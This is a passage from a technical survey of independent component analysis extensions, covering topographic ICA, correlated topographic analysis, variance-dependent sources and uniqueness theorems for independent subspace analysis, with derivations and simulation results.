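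Both runs produced striped Gabor patterns like those from ordinary ICA, but in a clear spatial order. Neighbouring filters had similar positions, orientations and frequencies but very different phases. As in ISA, adding the squared outputs of a neighbourhood gave a response that depended little on phase. Here, though, every position on the grid had such a sum, and adjacent sums shared most of their filters.

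To compare these sums with complex cells, the researchers trained a larger model on patches of 32 × 32 pixels, with 625 sources on a 25 × 25 torus. An earlier attempt with the small patches had been unsatisfactory, probably because there were too few filters for position to change smoothly across the map. For each neighbourhood and each single filter, they found the Gabor pattern that produced the strongest response, then varied one property of the pattern at a time. As the phase changed, the response of a neighbourhood usually stayed above half its maximum, while that of a single filter did not. Neighbourhoods also tolerated larger shifts in position than single filters, but were about as selective for orientation.

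The components from topographic ICA were almost as independent as those from ordinary ICA. A sum of the components' non-Gaussianity, which tracks how much dependence a rotation removes, differed by about 2% between the two methods, compared with about 50% between ordinary ICA and principal component analysis. The average mutual information between pairs of components was also too similar to tell the two ICA methods apart.

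Energy correlations fell with distance on the grid, as the model predicts, but then levelled off above zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues expected them to reach zero with much larger patches. The overall contrast of a patch is a likely reason for the plateau, because it raises or lowers all outputs together, wherever they are on the map.

Neurons with similar preferences also lie close together in the visual cortex. One explanation is that the brain needs less wiring if interacting cells are near each other. Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest that topographic ICA models this arrangement, although they call such arguments quite speculative. Engineers later used maps of this kind to pool features in image-recognition networks.

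### Seven bites in a row

The magnetoencephalography recording is a clearer test because the experimenters knew what some of the signals were. They kept frequencies between 0.5 and about 45 Hz and placed the 20 sources on a ring.

The seven signals from biting occupied positions 9 to 15, ordered by the side of the head they came from. If the algorithm had placed the signals at random, seven given signals would form an unbroken run only about once in 3,900 attempts. This cluster appeared practically every time the researchers restarted the algorithm with new initial values. The signals from sideways eye movements and blinks were at positions 18 and 19. Two given signals would be neighbours by chance about once in ten attempts, so this placement is weaker evidence on its own, but the researchers report that the eye cluster also appeared quite often.

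Positions 6 and 7 held signals from a digital watch, which lay a metre from the sensors, and the subject's heartbeat. The two have no plausible connection, and they were not consistently neighbours in repeated runs. On a ring, every source has two neighbours, even if it depends on no other source. A single map therefore does not show which neighbours are related. Repeated runs from different starting points help separate stable clusters from accidental ones.

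### Neighbours with linear correlation

Topographic ICA requires the sources to be uncorrelated, and its algorithm enforces this by making the filters perpendicular in whitened space. Real sources may be correlated, though. For example, when two image filters lie end to end along the same line, one long edge can drive both with the same sign, so their outputs are linearly correlated.

Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2012), in *Topographic Analysis of Correlated Components*, therefore proposed a model whose neighbours may have linear as well as energy correlations. They developed it further in *Correlated topographic analysis* (2013). The sources still have the form sᵢ = σᵢzᵢ, but neighbouring z's are now correlated Gaussian variables. If they have unit variance and covariance c, then

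cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) = c·E[σᵢσⱼ]

cov(sᵢ², sⱼ²) = cov(σᵢ², σⱼ²) + 2c²·E[σᵢ²σⱼ²].

Linear correlation thus also strengthens the energy correlation. The exact density is again intractable. After two approximations and a choice of fixed parameters, its logarithm becomes, up to a constant,

−Σᵢ |sᵢ| − Σᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁|.

The sum on the left is a standard ICA model for sparse sources. The sum on the right penalizes differences between neighbours. Neighbours with values 3 and 4 add 1 to this penalty, while 3 and −4 add 7. Topographic ICA treats both cases the same because their energies are equal.

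The only sign change that now leaves the likelihood unchanged is reversing all the signs at once. The ring of eight therefore has 16 × 2 = 32 equivalent versions, compared with 16 × 256 = 4,096 in topographic ICA and more than ten million in ICA. Like the count of orders, this count follows from the symmetries of the formula.

Because so few solutions are equivalent, an algorithm can easily get stuck at a wrong one. Sasaki and colleagues found that gradient ascent from a random start returned components in a nearly random order. When they started from the true solution, the objective ended higher, so the random order was only a local maximum. Their remedy is to run ordinary ICA first, then use dynamic programming to order the components and choose their signs, and finally maximize the full objective from there. The ordering step resembles the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest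 round trip through many cities. It stores only one best partial path for each component and sign, so it is fast but does not guarantee the best order.

The researchers then compared the three methods on 20 simulated sources with 30,000 samples, repeating each test 100 times. They also gave topographic ICA the improved search for an order. Correlated topographic analysis found the order when neighbours had energy correlations, linear correlations or both. Topographic ICA failed when the correlations were only linear. But when the true sources had no linear correlation, correlated topographic analysis separated them less accurately than the other two methods, presumably because its fixed penalty favours correlated neighbours even when the true sources are uncorrelated.

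Applied to text, the method arranged word categories on a ring. Sasaki and colleagues took the 200,000 most frequent words from 51,126 Wikipedia articles, counted the appearances of 1,000 common words within two places of each one, and reduced the counts to 60 sources. One source responded to units of time such as "hours" and "weeks", its neighbour to quantity words such as "few" and "several", and the next to numerals. Elsewhere on the ring, publishing, comics and popular music were adjacent.

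To check the order, they used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to measure the similarity of words in adjacent categories. The best of nine runs had a higher average similarity than the best run of topographic ICA (p = 0.045), but the worst did not differ significantly from that run (p = 0.162). The advantage over topographic ICA on text is therefore uncertain. Both methods found categories of similar quality.

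### Order from the data and order from the grid

The analyst chooses a map's grid, so not all of the map's order comes from the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues chose two dimensions for images because such maps are easy to display, and left open how many dimensions natural images would need.

The size and shape of the neighbourhood also affect the result. With 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, spatial frequency was an important factor in the arrangement of image features. With 5 × 5 neighbourhoods, orientation and position largely replaced it, and the features became longer. A cross-shaped neighbourhood of five positions gave only a weak order, and the features were closer to those of ordinary ICA. All three maps came from the same photographs, so the photographs alone do not determine how the features are ordered.

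The assumed form of dependence also affects the learned filters. On photographs, topographic ICA produced neighbouring filters with unrelated phases. With correlated topographic analysis, most filters had a phase near plus or minus a quarter of a cycle, so they detected edges instead of bars. This change probably reflects the new objective, since the penalty on differences rewards neighbours whose outputs agree in sign, and both experiments used much the same kind of photographs.

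Even independent sources can end up in a systematic order. Suppose four independent sources have unit variance. Two always have an energy of 1, and the other two have an energy of 4 a quarter of the time and zero otherwise. If the sources are arranged in two pairs and G(y) = −√y, the average sum of the two pairs' norms is about 2.34 when each pair contains sources of the same type and about 2.62 when each pair mixes the types. The likelihood is therefore higher when similar sources are together, although all four are independent. Neighbours on a map may be similar only in sparseness, so an analyst should measure their energy correlation before concluding that they depend on each other.

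A control experiment can identify some of the structure that does not come from the data. Sasaki and colleagues simulated 144 complex cells, with four orientations at each point of a 6 × 6 grid, and applied correlated topographic analysis to their outputs. On natural images, the map had separate regions for long contours, star-like features and "end-stopping" features, which respond to lines that end. When they replaced the images with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance, only the star-like features remained. These features therefore seem to come from the simulated cells or the method, while the contours reflect structure in the images that covariance does not capture.

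Topographic ICA scattered the star-like features more widely across its map. The researchers took this as evidence for their own method, but in this experiment they ran topographic ICA without the improved search for an order, so some of the difference may be due to the optimization.

### Estimating the structure from data

One can try to estimate which sources depend on each other instead of fixing the neighbours in advance. The approximate likelihood of topographic ICA is unsuitable for this because it is a lower bound, so the approximate density does not integrate to one, and its integral depends on the neighbourhood function h. When h is fixed, the integral is constant and does not affect the estimate of W. If h can vary, an algorithm that ignores the integral can raise the approximate likelihood without improving the fit.

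Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Dependency Structures for Non-Gaussian Components with Linear and Energy Correlations*, proposed a model with an adjustable structure. They gave it a firmer derivation in *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* (2015). The sources are Gaussian given a precision matrix, the inverse of a covariance matrix, and this matrix is itself random. Its off-diagonal entries are −uᵢⱼ, where the uᵢⱼ are independent and non-negative. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the u's in its row, including uᵢᵢ. The exponent of the Gaussian density then becomes

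−½( Σᵢ uᵢᵢsᵢ² + Σ_{i<j} uᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)² ).

A large uᵢⱼ therefore pulls sources i and j together. The determinant of the precision matrix again ties all the u's together and makes the integral intractable. The researchers replace it with the product of the uᵢᵢ, which is a lower bound. With a suitable distribution for the u's, the approximate log-density of the sources is, up to a constant,

−Σᵢ mᵢᵢ|sᵢ| − Σ_{i<j} mᵢⱼ|sᵢ − sⱼ|.

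The numbers mᵢⱼ form the dependency matrix M. If mᵢⱼ is zero, sources i and j are independent in the model once all other sources are known. The model reduces to ICA when every off-diagonal entry is zero. It becomes correlated topographic analysis when the diagonal entries and the entries for neighbours on a ring are one and all others are zero.

Sasaki and colleagues estimated M by score matching, which fits the slope of the log-density with respect to the data. The unknown normalizing constant doesn't depend on the data, so it drops out. For a fixed W, the objective is quadratic in the entries of M, and standard software can minimize it. The algorithm starts from an ICA solution and alternates between solving for M and taking a gradient step in W. In early trials, some off-diagonal entries grew so large that two filters became almost identical. The researchers therefore required the off-diagonal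 entries in each row to sum to no more than the diagonal entry.

They tested the method on 100 simulated data sets, each with ten sources and 20,000 samples. When the sources were independent, it performed about as well as ICA, while correlated topographic analysis was much worse. When three of the ten sources depended on one another, it separated the sources better than either of them and recovered the group in M. In a two-source illustration with a true correlation of 0.499, the new method's estimate was 0.472, while the sources estimated by ICA had almost no linear correlation (0.01).

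Without a grid, all 40,320 orders of eight sources are equivalent again, because one can reorder the rows and columns of M along with the sources. No information is lost, since M records which sources belong together. An analyst who wants a map can still draw one from M using multidimensional scaling, which places strongly dependent sources close together. On speech spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time, most off-diagonal entries of M were zero, and the map put features with similar frequencies near one another. By contrast, an earlier map of speech that Terashima and Okada made with topographic ICA often had neighbours that differed in frequency.

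The model can still find only some kinds of dependence. Any positive mᵢⱼ implies a positive linear correlation, so the model cannot represent sources that are correlated only in their energies, the case topographic ICA was designed for. Changing the sign of a source can make a negative correlation positive, but if three sources are all negatively correlated with one another, no choice of signs makes all the correlations positive. Sasaki and colleagues describe an extension with an extra coefficient of −1, 0 or 1 for each pair, which would cover both cases, but they left its estimation to future work because the objective would no longer be quadratic. In *Publications*, Hyvärinen lists a 2026 method that allows arbitrary dependence between the sources if the data come from several domains in which the variances of the sources differ.

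## Sources that share only their variance, 2000 to 2006

In topographic ICA, the analyst decides in advance which sources depend on each other by choosing the grid. A more general model leaves this open. Each source at time t is a product

sᵢ(t) = vᵢ(t)yᵢ(t)

of a non-negative activity level vᵢ and an underlying signal yᵢ. The underlying signals have zero mean and unit variance. They are independent of one another, of the activity levels and of their own past values. The activity levels can depend on one another, and on their own past, in any way. For example, two people who fall silent and raise their voices at the same moments have dependent activity levels, even if the fine detail of one voice gives no information about the other. Sources of this kind are called variance-dependent.

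Vision researchers had already used a similar model. In *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images* (2000), Wainwright and Simoncelli described the responses of neighbouring image filters as a vector of Gaussian variables multiplied by one positive random number. This product, called a Gaussian scale mixture, has heavy tails and correlated energies, as filter responses to photographs do. The variance-dependent model instead gives each source its own multiplier and does not require the underlying signals to be Gaussian.

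### Energies at different times

Hyvärinen and Hurri proposed a method for separating sources with dependent variances in *Blind separation of sources that have spatiotemporal variance dependencies* (2004). They called the problem double-blind because the analyst neither observes the sources nor assumes a parametric model of their dependence. The method requires activity levels to persist over time, so that high activity tends to follow high activity.

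Kawanabe and Müller (2005), in *Estimating Functions for Blind Separation When Sources Have Variance Dependencies*, restate the objective. Let ŝᵢ(t) be the output of filter i on whitened data and τ a fixed delay. Among orthogonal matrices W, the algorithm looks for the one that maximizes

J(W) = Σᵢ Σⱼ [cov(ŝᵢ(t)², ŝⱼ(t − τ)²)]².

Let K be the matrix of the same covariances for the true sources, with entries Kᵢⱼ = cov(sᵢ(t)², sⱼ(t − τ)²). Hyvärinen and Hurri proved that if K has full rank, J is largest when the outputs are the true sources, up to their order and signs.

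To see why, write each output as a combination Σₖ qᵢₖsₖ, where the coefficients form an orthogonal matrix. Squaring an output gives products of different sources, but these do not contribute to the covariance because the underlying signals are independent and have zero mean. The covariance between the energies of outputs i and j is therefore

Σₖ Σₗ qᵢₖ² Kₖₗ qⱼₗ².

The squared coefficients in each row and column sum to one, so every output covariance is a weighted average of the entries of K. This averaging can lower the sum of the squared covariances but cannot raise it. If K has full rank, the sum stays the same only when each output contains a single source.

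For example, if K has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it, J is 2 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.80 at the true sources. At 45 degrees, all four covariances equal 0.4 and J falls to 0.64. If every entry of K were 0.4, J would be 0.64 at every angle, and the method could not find the sources. This happens when both sources have the same activity level. The method also fails if the activity levels have no dependence over time, because K is then zero.

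The distributions of the underlying signals do not matter because yᵢ(t) and yⱼ(t − τ) are independent. Only their variances enter K, and these are fixed at one. The method can therefore separate sources even when the underlying signals are Gaussian.

### Why ordinary ICA can still work

In Hyvärinen and Hurri's simulations, ordinary ICA algorithms failed on variance-dependent sources. Kawanabe and Müller showed that the failures came mainly from the choice of simulated data, and that many of these algorithms remain consistent under the model.

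The main example is maximum likelihood with an assumed, and usually wrong, density for the sources. The algorithm stops when the average of φ(ŝᵢ)ŝⱼ is zero for every pair of different outputs, where φ is minus the derivative of the assumed log-density. Common choices of φ are tanh for heavy-tailed sources and the cube for flat ones.

True sources that are independent and have zero mean meet this condition because the average of φ(sᵢ)sⱼ is the product of two separate averages, and the average of sⱼ is zero. The same argument applies to variance-dependent sources when their activity levels are held fixed, since the two sources are then independent and the average of vⱼyⱼ is still zero. Because this is true for any activity levels, it also holds when they vary. Kawanabe and Müller note that it is enough for each source to have an expected value of zero given all the others, which is close to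 the mean independence in Mesters and Zwiernik's later theorem.

This argument shows that the true sources solve the equation on average. For the estimate to approach them as the data grow, the solution must also be stable against small sampling errors. With the sources scaled so that the average of φ(sᵢ)sᵢ is one, Kawanabe and Müller's theorem requires three conditions, in addition to standard regularity assumptions:

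1. For every pair of sources, φ(sᵢ)²sⱼ² has a finite average. This excludes activity levels with extremely heavy tails.
2. The average of φ′(sᵢ)sᵢ² is not −1. Any increasing φ, including tanh and the cube, satisfies this automatically.
3. For every pair of different sources, the average of φ′(sᵢ)sⱼ² times the average of φ′(sⱼ)sᵢ² is not 1.

The resulting consistency is local. With enough data, the equation has a solution close to the true sources, but it may have other solutions, and an algorithm may converge to one of them. Kawanabe and Müller also point out that nobody had yet proved that the model itself is identifiable.

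The analysis also covers several other methods. FastICA, a widely used algorithm that maximizes the non-Gaussianity of its outputs, also has the true sources as a solution on average. TDSEP/SOBI can't work under this model because it uses covariances between different times, and the sources have none.

### Kurtosis at different angles

The formula for the kurtosis of two neighbours on a topographic map also applies here when the underlying signals are Gaussian. To derive it, scale the activity levels so that v₁² and v₂² have a mean of one. Let V be the variance of each of these squares and ρ the correlation between them. Because a standard Gaussian variable has a fourth moment of 3,

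E[s₁⁴] = E[s₂⁴] = 3(1 + V) and E[s₁²s₂²] = 1 + ρV.

Now take the combination cos(a)s₁ + sin(a)s₂. When one expands its fourth power, the terms with odd powers of a source average to zero. The fourth moment is therefore

cos⁴(a)E[s₁⁴] + 6cos²(a)sin²(a)E[s₁²s₂²] + sin⁴(a)E[s₂⁴].

Since cos⁴(a) + sin⁴(a) equals 1 − 2cos²(a)sin²(a), subtracting 3 gives a kurtosis of

3V[1 − 2(1 − ρ)cos²(a)sin²(a)].

The kurtosis is 3V along either true source. At 45 degrees, it is 1.5V for ρ = 0, 2.25V for ρ = 0.5 and 3V for ρ = 1. A correlation of 0.5 between the variances halves the drop in kurtosis between the sources, from 50% to 25%, but the peaks remain at the true sources.

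When ρ is 1, the two sources have the same activity level and form a spherical block, so an analyst can recover only the plane they span. The third condition of Kawanabe and Müller's theorem fails here for every φ. Integration by parts for Gaussian variables shows that the average of φ′(s₁)s₂² equals the average of φ(s₁)s₁, which the scaling has set to one. *Adaptive Blind Separation of Two Dependent Sources* (2019) calls it a very interesting problem to find all inseparable pairs of dependent sources, which are the counterpart of Gaussian pairs in ordinary ICA.

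If the underlying signals are not Gaussian and the two sources have equal fourth moments, the same expansion shows that the kurtosis is highest at the true sources when E[s₁⁴] > 3E[s₁²s₂²] and lowest there when E[s₁⁴] < 3E[s₁²s₂²]. If the two sides are equal, the kurtosis is constant. For the cubic φ, the third condition of the theorem excludes exactly this case.

An algorithm can use either a maximum or a minimum, but it has to search for the right one. Maximum likelihood favours low fourth moments when φ is cubic and heavy tails when φ is tanh. The wrong function can therefore lead to the wrong directions, even though the true sources solve the equation.

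### Eight simulated data sets

Kawanabe and Müller tested the theory on five sources with 10,000 samples each, and repeated every test with 100 random mixtures. They measured errors with the Amari index, which is zero for perfect separation. TDSEP/SOBI, which cannot extract any information about the mixing from these sources, scored about 15 or 16.

The simulations used three types of underlying signal. Laplace signals have heavy tails, and uniform signals have a flat distribution. Signed fourth roots of uniform variables have even lower kurtosis than uniform signals, because their values cluster near two opposite extremes. The table gives the median Amari index for four methods.

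| Activity levels | Underlying signals | Likelihood, tanh | Likelihood, cubic | FastICA, tanh | Double-blind |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random, persisting over time | Fourth roots | 8.25 | 11.32 | 9.25 | 0.52 |
| Random, persisting over time | Uniform | 0.30 | 27.77 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Sine waves of different frequencies | Laplace | 0.17 | 29.97 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Sine waves of different frequencies | Fourth roots | 19.21 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
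| One common sine wave | Laplace | 0.39 | 28.37 | 0.48 | 6.45 |
| One common sine wave | Fourth roots | 26.53 | 0.14 | 27.04 | 22.05 |
| Random, no dependence over time | Laplace | 0.35 | 28.43 | 0.44 | 7.63 |
| Random, no dependence over time | Fourth roots | 27.38 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 18.56 |

The first row follows Hyvärinen and Hurri's experiment, and only their double-blind method separates the sources well. The varying activity levels add heavy tails to the very flat fourth-root signals, and the two effects nearly cancel, so the sources look almost Gaussian. When uniform signals replace the fourth roots, the effects no longer nearly cancel, and FastICA and likelihood with tanh both have lower errors than the double-blind method.

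The double-blind method fails in the last four rows, as its theory predicts. K is almost singular with a common sine wave and almost zero without dependence over time. At least one version of maximum likelihood succeeds in each of these rows, but an analyst would have to know which version to use, because the wrong one gives scores between 26 and 29, worse than those of TDSEP/SOBI.

The hardest case for FastICA is fourth-root signals that share the sine-wave activity level 1 + 0.9 sin(πt/500). The rule for fourth moments gives a kurtosis of about −0.90 for each source, 0.84 for an equal mixture of two sources, and 1.89 for an equal mixture of all five. An algorithm that maximizes the absolute value of kurtosis can therefore select the mixture of five instead of a source. Maximum likelihood with the cubic φ favors only low fourth moments, so it recovers the sources.

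Kawanabe and Müller attribute these failures to limited data and local optima. When they started FastICA at the true solution and used 50,000 samples, the cubic version gave valid results in all 100 trials and the tanh version in 89. JADE, an ICA algorithm based on fourth-order cumulants, succeeded in 92 trials with 200,000 samples. These results support local consistency, but an analyst with real data cannot start at the true solution.

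### Two people counting at once

Kawanabe and Müller also mixed recordings of speech. In one test, one speaker counted from one to ten in English while another counted in Spanish. The researchers inserted a short pause at a different position in each recording, which raised the correlation between the activity levels to 0.65. In the other, they used two recordings of Japanese text and adjusted the syllable lengths and volume of one until the correlation reached 0.74.

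Maximum likelihood with tanh separated both pairs almost perfectly, with median scores of 0.03 and 0.01. FastICA usually succeeded too. The cubic version of maximum likelihood failed, with scores of 3.82 and 3.73, where the worst possible score for two sources is 4. This fits the theory, since speech has heavy tails.

TDSEP/SOBI cannot work under the model, but it also separated the speech because real speech has correlations between successive samples, which the model excludes. The recordings therefore do not exactly match the theorem's assumptions, but they show that ordinary ICA can tolerate strongly dependent loudness. Kawanabe and Müller conjecture that separation depends on the signals' fine statistical structure and not on their coarse changes in amplitude.

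### Matching fourth moments

In *A quasi-stochastic gradient algorithm for variance-dependent component analysis* (2006), Hyvärinen and Shimizu looked for a method that doesn't require dependence over time or a choice between heavy-tailed and flat signals. They and Kano had earlier proposed fitting the model directly to the second and fourth moments of the data.

After whitening, the unknowns are an orthogonal mixing matrix A and a symmetric matrix C with entries E[sᵢ²sⱼ²]. Together they determine every fourth moment of the whitened data, because any fourth moment of the sources in which a source appears an odd number of times is zero. The method looks for the A and C that minimize the squared difference between each observed moment and the model's prediction, summed over all choices of four indices.

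The number of terms grows with the fourth power of the number of sources. Ten sources give 10,000 terms, and 100 sources give 100 million. Instead of computing the whole sum, the new algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Choose four indices at random.
2. Compute the gradient of that one squared difference with respect to A and C.
3. Adjust both matrices by a small multiple of the gradient, after projecting the gradient for A onto the directions that keep it orthogonal to first order.
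4. Make A exactly orthogonal again.

On average, these steps move in the same direction as the gradient of the full sum. The randomness comes from the choice of moments, and each observed moment is still an average over all data points.

Hyvärinen and Shimizu tested the algorithm on ten sources with identical activity levels. The shared level was the absolute value of a Gaussian variable with outliers clipped. It was independent over time, so the double-blind method could not work. The underlying signals were again signed fourth roots of uniform variables. The algorithm recovered 87.4% of the sources with 3,000 samples and about 97.6% with 5,000 or more. FastICA recovered none with either kurtosis or tanh.

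The researchers attribute FastICA's failure to its reliance on independence. They also use two sources to illustrate a more specific conflict, in which the underlying signals have flat distributions but their changing activity levels give the sources heavy tails. In the ten-source test, the kurtosis is about 0.3 along each source and 3.0 halfway between two of them, so searching for high kurtosis leads away from the sources. The test did not include maximum likelihood with the cubic φ, which had worked on Kawanabe and Müller's similar data. Hyvärinen and Shimizu object that this approach requires the analyst to know in advance which φ suits the signals, and that its other conditions are difficult to check.

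Their own method has a different weakness. Fourth moments are sensitive to outliers, and they left open how serious this would be with real data. The moments also do not always identify the sources. Suppose that s₁ and s₂ have the same fourth moment and that E[s₁²sₖ²] equals E[s₂²sₖ²] for every other source sₖ. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, then fit the model just as well with a different C. For example,

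E[(s₁ + s₂)³(s₁ − s₂)] = E[s₁⁴] − E[s₂⁴] = 0,

and the other moments that must vanish also do so. All ten sources in the simulation had the same distribution, so the high success rate depended partly on which of several equally good solutions the algorithm reached.

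## What block models can recover, 2004 to 2012

Cardoso's block model came without a proof that its blocks are unique. If two analysts each find a linear transformation that turns the same data into independent groups of sources, the model's definition alone does not guarantee that their groups match. Theis (2004), in *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis*, proved that the groups must match if they are all the same size and some fairly weak restrictions hold. By 2012, the result covered groups of any size, and researchers knew some conditions under which ordinary ICA finds the groups.

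### Blocks that cannot be split

More than one set of blocks can meet the requirement that blocks be independent of one another. Suppose that six sources are mutually independent and an analyst looks for three blocks of two. The sources can be paired in 15 ways, all of which give independent blocks, but the blocks span different planes. If the block sizes are also free, there are 203 possible groupings, including a single block of all six sources, which meets the requirement trivially because there is no other block.

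A block that is only partly dependent causes the same problem. If sources a and b depend on each other, and c and d are independent of everything else, a model with blocks of three and one fits the data equally well with {a, b, c} and {d} or with {a, b, d} and {c}.

*Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (Theis, 2006) removed this freedom by allowing only irreducible blocks. A block is irreducible if no invertible linear change of its coordinates splits it into smaller independent parts. The four-point example of uncorrelated but dependent variables is reducible, because a 45-degree rotation makes its coordinates independent. A pair that takes three values with equal probability, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, is irreducible, because two independent coordinates with at least two values each would produce at least four points.

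Any random vector can be split into independent irreducible blocks. One splits it into independent parts if possible, then does the same with each part, and the process ends because the dimensions keep shrinking. The model therefore applies to all data, but the result may be a single block that contains everything. For example, when sources lie on a ring with overlapping neighbourhoods, each depends on the next, so they cannot be divided into independent blocks. In photographs, the overall contrast of a patch similarly makes the sources dependent.

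### The theorems

Theis's main theorem assumes that the data have a finite covariance matrix and contain no Gaussian component that is independent of the rest. The decomposition into independent irreducible blocks is then unique up to reordering blocks of the same size and applying any invertible linear map within each block. These ambiguities correspond to permutation and scaling in ICA.

Gaussian sources need separate treatment because, as in ICA, the data cannot determine rotations among them. An irreducible Gaussian block always has one dimension, since decorrelating a Gaussian vector makes its coordinates independent. Theis therefore collects all the Gaussian sources into one part. Theis and Kawanabe had proved in *Uniqueness of non-gaussian subspace analysis* that the division into a Gaussian and a non-Gaussian subspace is unique if the Gaussian one is as large as possible. Theis, Kawanabe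 and Müller (2011) showed in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction* that this condition is also necessary.

Combining the two results gives a theorem that requires only a finite covariance. The non-Gaussian blocks are unique as before, and the data determine the Gaussian part as a whole but not the sources within it. In *Joint Independent Subspace Analysis*, Lahat and Jutten later studied Gaussian blocks that appear in several linked data sets. A single data set is not enough to identify these blocks, but the correlations across sets are enough under certain conditions.

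Theis published only a sketch of the proof, and *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) also contains only a sketch. Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, showed that the decomposition is unique for any data with finite covariance, up to what they call trivial indeterminacies. With more than one Gaussian source, these have to include rotations of the Gaussian part. Gutch and Theis conclude that the data also determine the block sizes. So although Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose to give every block four dimensions as a modelling decision, there are in principle correct sizes.

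Theis's 2006 definition requires the blocks to be only *pairwise* independent, but the theorem needs them to be mutually independent. For example, suppose two sources are independent fair coin tosses with values 1 and −1, and a third is their product. The three sources are pairwise independent, yet any two determine the third. The pairwise definition would accept them either as one block of three or as three blocks of one, whereas mutual independence allows only the single block.

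### Why two decompositions must agree

The proof uses the characteristic function of a random vector s, φ(t) = E[exp(i tᵀs)], where i is the imaginary unit. If s and t are split into two parts in the same way, the parts of s are independent exactly when φ(t) is a function of the first part of t times a function of the second. *Multidimensional independent component analysis using characteristic functions* (Theis, 2005) had already used this property in an elementary proof for blocks of equal size.

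The argument is short for two single sources. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, and suppose that the combinations y₁ = as₁ + bs₂ and y₂ = cs₁ + ds₂ are also independent. Write g₁ and g₂ for the logarithms of the characteristic functions of s₁ and s₂. Near zero, the log characteristic function of (y₁, y₂) is then

g₁(at₁ + ct₂) + g₂(bt₁ + dt₂).

Since y₁ and y₂ are independent, this must also be a sum of a function of t₁ and a function of t₂, so differentiating once with respect to each gives zero:

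ac·g₁″(at₁ + ct₂) + bd·g₂″(bt₁ + dt₂) = 0.

Finite variance ensures that the second derivatives exist. Because the mixing is invertible, the two arguments can vary separately, so each term must be constant. If a and c are both nonzero, g₁″ is constant, so s₁ is Gaussian. A non-Gaussian source can therefore appear in only one of the two combinations.

With blocks, the second derivatives are matrices, and the same identity constrains only some of their entries, so the general proof also needs irreducibility. Theis shows that any irreducible independent component X of the data must coincide with one of the original blocks, up to a change of coordinates. The proof reduces to the case of two blocks S₁ and S₂, where S₁ is irreducible, larger than S₂ and of the same dimension as X. Then X = B₁S₁ + B₂S₂. B₁ is invertible by linear algebra, and the harder step is to prove, using characteristic functions,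 that B₂ is zero.

### Counting solutions for six sources

For six non-Gaussian sources in whitened data, the unknown orthogonal matrix has 15 degrees of freedom, which can be thought of as angles. In ICA, the data determine all of them, leaving only the order and signs of the sources undetermined. There are therefore 6! × 2⁶ = 46,080 equivalent solutions.

Suppose the sources form irreducible blocks of sizes 3, 2 and 1. Without whitening, each block can be multiplied by any invertible matrix of its size, which leaves 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 free entries. Whitening restricts these matrices to orthogonal ones. A rotation in three dimensions has three angles, a rotation in the plane has one, and a single source has only a sign, so four angles remain free. Each block can also be reflected, which gives 2³ = 8 separate families of solutions. No two blocks can be exchanged, because they all differ in size.

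Three blocks of size 2 have one free angle each. The blocks can be arranged in six orders, and each block can be reflected or not, which gives 6 × 8 = 48 families.

| Structure | Separate families | Free angles in each family | Angles that the data determine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six single sources | 46,080 | 0 | 15 |
| Blocks of 3, 2 and 1 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| Three blocks of 2 | 48 | 3 | 12 |

The earlier counts for topographic maps came from the symmetries of the model, so they might have missed other solutions. For block models, the uniqueness theorem rules out other solutions. Two analysts can check whether their results agree by multiplying one separating matrix by the inverse of the other. With blocks of size 3, 2 and 1, the product should consist of an orthogonal 3 × 3 matrix, an orthogonal 2 × 2 matrix and a 1 or −1, with zeros everywhere else.

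All solutions share the subspaces, the oblique projections onto them and, after whitening, the norm of each block, but the axes inside a block can differ, and so can anything that depends on them, such as the value or sparseness of a single source. In the triangle example, scaled to unit variance, all three corners lie at distance √2 from the origin, whatever the axes. If the first axis points at a corner, the first source has a skewness of about 0.71. If it runs parallel to the side opposite that corner, the skewness is zero. An analyst can still prefer one set of axes, perhaps because it makes the sources sparse, but independence between blocks does not justify that choice.

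### Running ICA first

The uniqueness theorem does not show how to find the blocks. Cardoso had observed that running ordinary ICA and then grouping its outputs often finds them. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, 2006) proved that this works under a condition on the entropy of the sources. Their *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* extended the result to complex-valued data.

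The entropy H(y) = −∫p(y) log p(y) dy measures how spread out a density p is. Among variables with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so ICA can look for the orthogonal matrix that minimizes the sum of the entropies of its outputs. For a block with sources u₁, …, u_d, the condition is

H(Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ wᵢ²H(uᵢ)

for all weights whose squares sum to one. In words, a mixture of the block's sources must have at least the weighted average of their entropies.

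The proof has three steps. Let output i be yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼsⱼ, where W is orthogonal.

1. Collect the terms of yᵢ by block. The blocks are independent, so a standard result called the entropy power inequality applies. It implies that H(yᵢ) is at least the weighted average of the entropies of the blocks' parts, each rescaled to unit variance.
2. Apply the condition inside each block. Together with the first step, this gives H(yᵢ) ≥ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²H(sⱼ).
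3. Add up the outputs. The squared entries in each column of W sum to one, so Σᵢ H(yᵢ) ≥ Σⱼ H(sⱼ).

The true sources therefore minimize the ICA objective, even though some of them depend on one another. The inequality in the first step is strict when an output mixes non-Gaussian parts of different blocks, so such an output cannot belong to a minimum. The outputs then only need to be sorted into blocks. The result assumes that the algorithm finds the lowest possible sum of entropies, but practical methods approximate the entropy and may stop at a local minimum.

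Spherical blocks satisfy the condition because every direction in them has the same distribution and hence the same entropy, which makes the two sides equal. Two-dimensional blocks also satisfy it if a 90-degree rotation leaves their density unchanged, as with a density spread over a plus sign. The direction with the lowest entropy then has a perpendicular direction with the same entropy, and the condition holds with these two as axes. This choice is allowed because the model does not fix the axes.

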